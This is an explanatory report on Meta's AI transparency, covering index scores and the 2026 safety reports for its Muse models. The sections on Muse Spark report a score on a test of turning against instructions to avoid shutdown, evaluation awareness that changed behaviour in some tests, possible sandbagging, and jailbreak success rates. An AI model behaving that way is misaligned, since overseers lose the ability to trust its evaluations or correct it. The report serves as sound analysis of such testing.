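Meta fell by 29 points, about 16 more than these five did on average. This comparison understates the gap between Meta and other companies because it leaves out three that the researchers also scored in both years. AI21 Labs fell by 9, while Writer rose by 16 and IBM by 31. With them included, the average fall is only 3.25 points, about 26 less than Meta's. The new rules alone are unlikely to explain a gap of either size.

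However, neither 16 nor 26 measures how much less Meta disclosed. Both figures rest on the assumption that the new rules would have lowered Meta's score about as much as they lowered the others', but changes ranged from −37 to +31, so there is hardly a typical company to compare it with. Mistral's main model, for example, had gone from open to closed weights, and the researchers had to write its report. Some new indicators are also easier to meet for companies that run their models on their own servers. A company that gives its model away often can't know which businesses use it most or how many queries they send. The list of dropped items and the missing research paper are better evidence of a real decline, because neither depends on how the points are added up.

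The change in reporting does not explain Meta's low score either. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while companies whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. Meta wrote its own report and still had the lowest score of the seven companies that did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not write its own, scored 32.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are one reason companies avoid describing their training data. Meta was defending such a suit at the time. They also point out that IBM earned every point for inputs, so secrecy is partly a choice. IBM is an imperfect comparison because it put the cost of building its model at about $10 million and had far less to hide from competitors than a company training at Meta's scale. But copyright does not explain why Meta left out its risk results even though OpenAI and Anthropic published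 theirs.

### What a point is worth

All indicators count equally, so publishing the terms of use earns as much as publishing the results of a risk evaluation. A model can also score well despite serious gaps. Llama 2 came first in 2023 although Meta had not named its pretraining data, which according to the OSAI Index was "described only in the vaguest terms". Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. They list yes-or-no scoring among the index's limitations, say they were "quite generous" and usually rounded half-points up, and warn that companies can treat transparency as a game. They advise readers to use the reports themselves, which contain much more than the totals. This is good advice in Meta's case, because the total gives the same single point to the energy figure, which Meta could have worked out with one multiplication, as to the risk results, which are a serious omission.

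A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. In 2024, information that companies published for the first time during the process added 14.2 points to the average. That information is now public, so the gain in transparency is real even if the index prompted it. Wan and colleagues also checked six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as released code or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the rest averaged 3.5, which suggests that the first group was somewhat more open anyway. Still, some of Meta's zeros may reflect an incomplete report. Meta left the questions on data processing blank, although it could have cited the launch post's remark about discarding easy fine-tuning examples. That remark alone would probably not have earned a point, since the scorers wanted a complete list of methods.

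Most of the items Meta missed cannot be learned from a model's weights, but its supporters' main objection could be that the index gives open weights too little credit. Releasing the weights earns only one point directly. Meta got a second point for explaining that researchers don't need free credits to use a model they can download, and a third because its public code shows the full architecture. When the researchers asked how fast the model runs, Meta replied that any developer could measure this, and it got no point. That reply was reasonable, and the index does undervalue open release in this case.

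Wan and colleagues answer that openness and transparency are different things, as Meta had recognised in 2023. The two do tend to go together. In 2025 the five open developers averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones, which don't release their models' weights. But that lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, probably the three best-known developers of open models, averaged about 30, which is below the average for closed developers.

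The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website and predates Meta's Muse models. Meta moved away from open weights with the first of these models, Muse Spark, according to the article *Life After Llama*.

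## What Meta has reported on its Muse models in 2026

In 2026 Meta published far more about the severe risks of its models than it had for Llama, but much less about how it built them. Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, came out on 8 April. People could use it through the Meta AI assistant but not download it. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Until those arrived, outsiders could no longer test Meta's latest model on their own machines, which was the kind of openness Meta had stressed most in 2023.

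On the same day, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, which cover a model's severe risks, tests, safeguards and release decision. Meta announced both in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), where it promised to explain what it had found and "where our evaluations fell short".

### What the new framework promises

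In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to publish a report "for each closed or open Frontier AI release", giving the model's risk level, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Meta's UK submission made no such general promise. The reports will also compare the model with similar ones and describe the time and resources spent on testing and the access that testers had. The UK government had asked for much of this in 2023.

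The promise is loosely worded in places. Reports are due "in a timely manner", and Meta can redact trade secrets, although it says it will explain redactions where it safely can. In the same section, Meta also refers to the report as "published alongside the model's closed or open release", which suggests same-day publication.

In the old framework, Meta planned to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers. In the new one, it mentions papers as one of the benefits of an open approach, but it commits to publishing only the risk reports and a "model spec", which describes how each model is meant to behave.

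Meta also says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using frontier models inside the company and, "as appropriate", give "relevant authorities" a summary. In 2023 it quoted a pledge to share information with governments but didn't describe how it would do so. The newer commitment at least describes a procedure, though Meta does not name the authorities here.

The framework has three risk levels: critical, high, and moderate or lower. A model reaches the high level if it could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the model a level based on its risk without safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, and the Chief AI Officer approves the release. Outside experts may advise but have no veto.

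### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning a model that acts in ways people cannot reliably oversee or stop. Muse Spark reached the high level only for chemical and biological risks. Meta describes the unprotected model as "likely" to reach that level in the abstract, but says in the summary of risks that it "meets" it. Meta seems to have decided that it could not rule out a material contribution to an attack, and chosen to treat the model as high risk. This is the cautious way to handle doubt, and the finding is more informative than anything Meta had published about Llama 4.

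Some of the chemical and biological tests measured scientific knowledge and help with laboratory problems. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 49.5%. Other tests covered "bottlenecks", tasks closer to making or using a weapon. On these, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it did not name, presumably to avoid directing attackers to them. The best of the three matched Muse Spark on carrying out an operation (92.0 each) and beat it on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), but did worse on chemical ones (53.3 against 66.7). So at least some of the ability that worried Meta was already available in an open model.

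Meta's safeguards include training the model to refuse, detecting people who repeatedly try to misuse it, and monitoring users' behaviour over longer periods. Meta rated the remaining risk with these safeguards as "moderate or lower" and released the model in Meta AI. The main published evidence is the refusal rate. On one set of hazardous biology requests, Muse Spark refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

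The 98.0% refusal rate is a strong result, but it covers a fixed set of requests. Automated attackers that adapted their approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers also found a handful of working attacks, most of which Meta fixed before launch. The automated attacks did not directly test weapons safeguards, but they are a reason not to treat 98.0% as the chance of stopping a determined person.

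Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks as moderate or lower, even without relying on the model to refuse requests, because the model was not good enough at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of security exercises, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of a slightly smaller set.

Meta gave the same rating for loss of control. It judged the model too limited at long, independent research to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to test it, and found that the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task. However, Muse Spark scored 47.7 on a test of whether a model turns against its instructions, for example to avoid being shut down. Lower scores are better, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta considered Muse Spark's score acceptable but worth monitoring.

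### A model that knew it was being tested

Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, told Meta that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably being tested. If it behaves well for that reason, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

Meta investigated and found evidence that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three tested dangerous capabilities or affected the release decision. Most were external tests whose materials are public, which Meta thinks may have contributed. On Meta's own tests for dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

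This is only partly reassuring, because Meta counted cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test, and a model might suspect one without writing so. In a footnote, Meta accepts the more general problem that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Meta did not have to include either the 3 in 20 figure or the footnote, and both help a reader decide how far to trust the other results.

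### What the Muse Spark report leaves out

The report is more than 150 pages long, but its table of contents has no section on training data, architecture or training method. The Llama 2 paper gave the amount of data and a detailed training method, but only a phrase on weapons tests. Meta did roughly the reverse with Muse Spark, so its reporting is now much more useful than in 2023 for judging whether a release was reasonable, but less useful to an engineer trying to learn how to build such a model.

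Meta's launch material adds little. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said its new methods could reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Readers cannot work out from this efficiency claim how much computing power Meta used to train Muse Spark, which is more capable than Maverick. In the post about its new framework, Meta mentioned filtering the training data for safety but did not say what it filtered out.

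Meta has commercial reasons to withhold training details. It now sells access to some Muse models, and its training methods are worth more to competitors if its models are close to the frontier. These reasons don't explain why it would withhold a rough token count, which it published for Llama 2, 3 and 4.

### How soon each report appeared

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Main safety document |
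|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Safety & Preparedness Report, dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradual, announced on 8 April | Closed | Safety & Preparedness Report, dated 3 June |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed | Evaluation Report, dated 9 July |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open | Model card |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed | Model card |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open | Model card, with a full report promised "soon" |

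On 8 April Meta wrote that the Muse Spark report "details the specific evaluations", but the report is dated 28 April. For those 20 days, readers seem to have had Meta's conclusions without most of the evidence. The delay mattered less than it would have for Llama, because Meta could still withdraw Muse Spark.

Meta's next report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), covered a version of Muse Spark that uses several copies of the model to work on a hard problem. Meta reran only the tests that it thought extra reasoning might affect, assumed that the new version's hacking ability was the same as Muse Spark's, and kept the same risk levels. It also named the consultancies and research groups that had helped with the biological and chemical work (Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio). It had not named the outside experts in its Llama 3 weapons test.

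Meta's timing was best with Muse Spark 1.1, for which *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and the evaluation report are both dated 9 July. The model was much better at hacking, solving 92.9% of the Cybench challenges. Meta therefore said in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out high risk for cyberattacks, as well as for chemical and biological weapons, before safeguards. It again rated the risk after safeguards as moderate or lower. It declined to describe all the safeguards, saying that doing so would weaken them, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check that rating fully.

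For this report, Meta also tested a version of the model that had never been trained to refuse, to find out what it could do at its most helpful. Meta had described no such test for Llama 3. Several of Muse Spark's weaknesses had shrunk. For example, the score for turning against instructions fell from 47.7 to 1.1. Scores may not be comparable between reports, though. Meta gives the original Muse Spark an average of 46.2 on biological design tools in the April report and 39.2 in the July report, so it may have changed the test or the scoring.

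After July, Meta switched to model cards. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the company's most capable models to date and refers readers to a model card for evaluation details. A fuller report was to follow, but Meta does not seem to have published one by early December. A model card can contain a lot of information, and "timely" has no fixed meaning, but in July Meta published a full report on a less capable model the day it was released.

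It is harder to say what Meta had to report for the smaller updates. Under the framework, an update needs a new report if it involves much more computing power, crosses a risk threshold or materially increases dangerous abilities, and Meta judges whether it does. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say then whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's AI chief said the model had brought the company closer to its leading rivals, but general progress does not by itself require a new report. Muse Glimmer may not count as frontier AI at all, because it has only 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Meta's large models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* accompanies the weights, and the base model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA.

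### The return to open weights

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. The release supplied some of the missing technical information. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and anyone who downloads the model can examine its architecture. Muse Wonder remains closed, and Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep it that way.

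A full report matters more for this release than for any other Muse release. Meta found that both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high level before safeguards, and it reduced the risk with refusals and monitoring, which protect far less once people can download the model. Meta also left tests of malicious retraining out of the Contemplating report in June because users had no access to the model, a reason that does not apply when the weights are public.

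Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations. It said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". In the launch post, Meta did not explain how the model met them without monitoring. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It also called the framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", without saying whether this was a new framework or April's renamed.

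In its April framework, Meta committed to updating a report promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, such as when a model goes from closed to open release. Publishing the full report before releasing the weights would have let outsiders challenge the safety case while Meta could still act on their objections.

### What governments require or request

The EU's AI Act now requires Meta and other companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's template covers the broad amount of each type of data, the main public datasets and the web domains from which the company collected the most material. Owners of large websites might therefore learn something that no Llama paper disclosed, but novelists probably would not, because companies do not have to list individual works.

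Meta has published such a summary for Muse Spark. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, scored its document section at 72 for transparency but 48 for usefulness. A company can complete a form properly and still describe its data too broadly for anyone to act on, which may explain the difference. Even so, the summary covers a subject that Meta did not include in the contents of its own long report.

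Open weights would not free Meta from most of these duties. As Constantin points out, the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way, and outsiders cannot hold it to the code's more detailed commitments.

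California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to the subject of Meta's new reports. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks of using such models internally. Meta's framework contains similar provisions, including confidential channels for employees who report a danger to public safety. So the law now requires some of what looks like voluntary improvement since 2023.

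The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 2.6 times the figure Meta published for its largest Llama 3 model. Without an equivalent figure for Muse Spark, outsiders cannot tell whether the law required a summary on 8 April or whether Meta's launch-day post would have been enough.

Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company during a security test. Meta's rating of the model's cyber risk assumed the safeguards of the public service, which a test may not include, so the breach does not by itself disprove the rating. But Meta gives involvement in "a major incident" as another example of when it would update a report, and a break-in at a real company could reasonably count as one. SB 53 might not require Meta to report the breach to the state, because the law's 15-day deadline covers critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly by death, injury or catastrophic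 harm.

The latest federal commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 Meta and other companies signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor could check the judgements Meta's executives now make about their own models, and could examine details of safeguards that Meta has good reason not to publish. The public would learn more only if the auditor or Meta published the findings.

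The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, moved Meta from sixth to fourth in its summer 2026 ranking of AI companies. The institute grades safety practice as a whole. The six areas it graded in 2025 included information sharing, risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable systems. A company can rise by testing its models better while disclosing no more about its data, and its rank also depends on what its competitors do. The new framework and reports may well have helped Meta, but it still has a low score on the Transparency Index, which gives many of its points for the information about data and training that Meta left out of its Muse Spark report.
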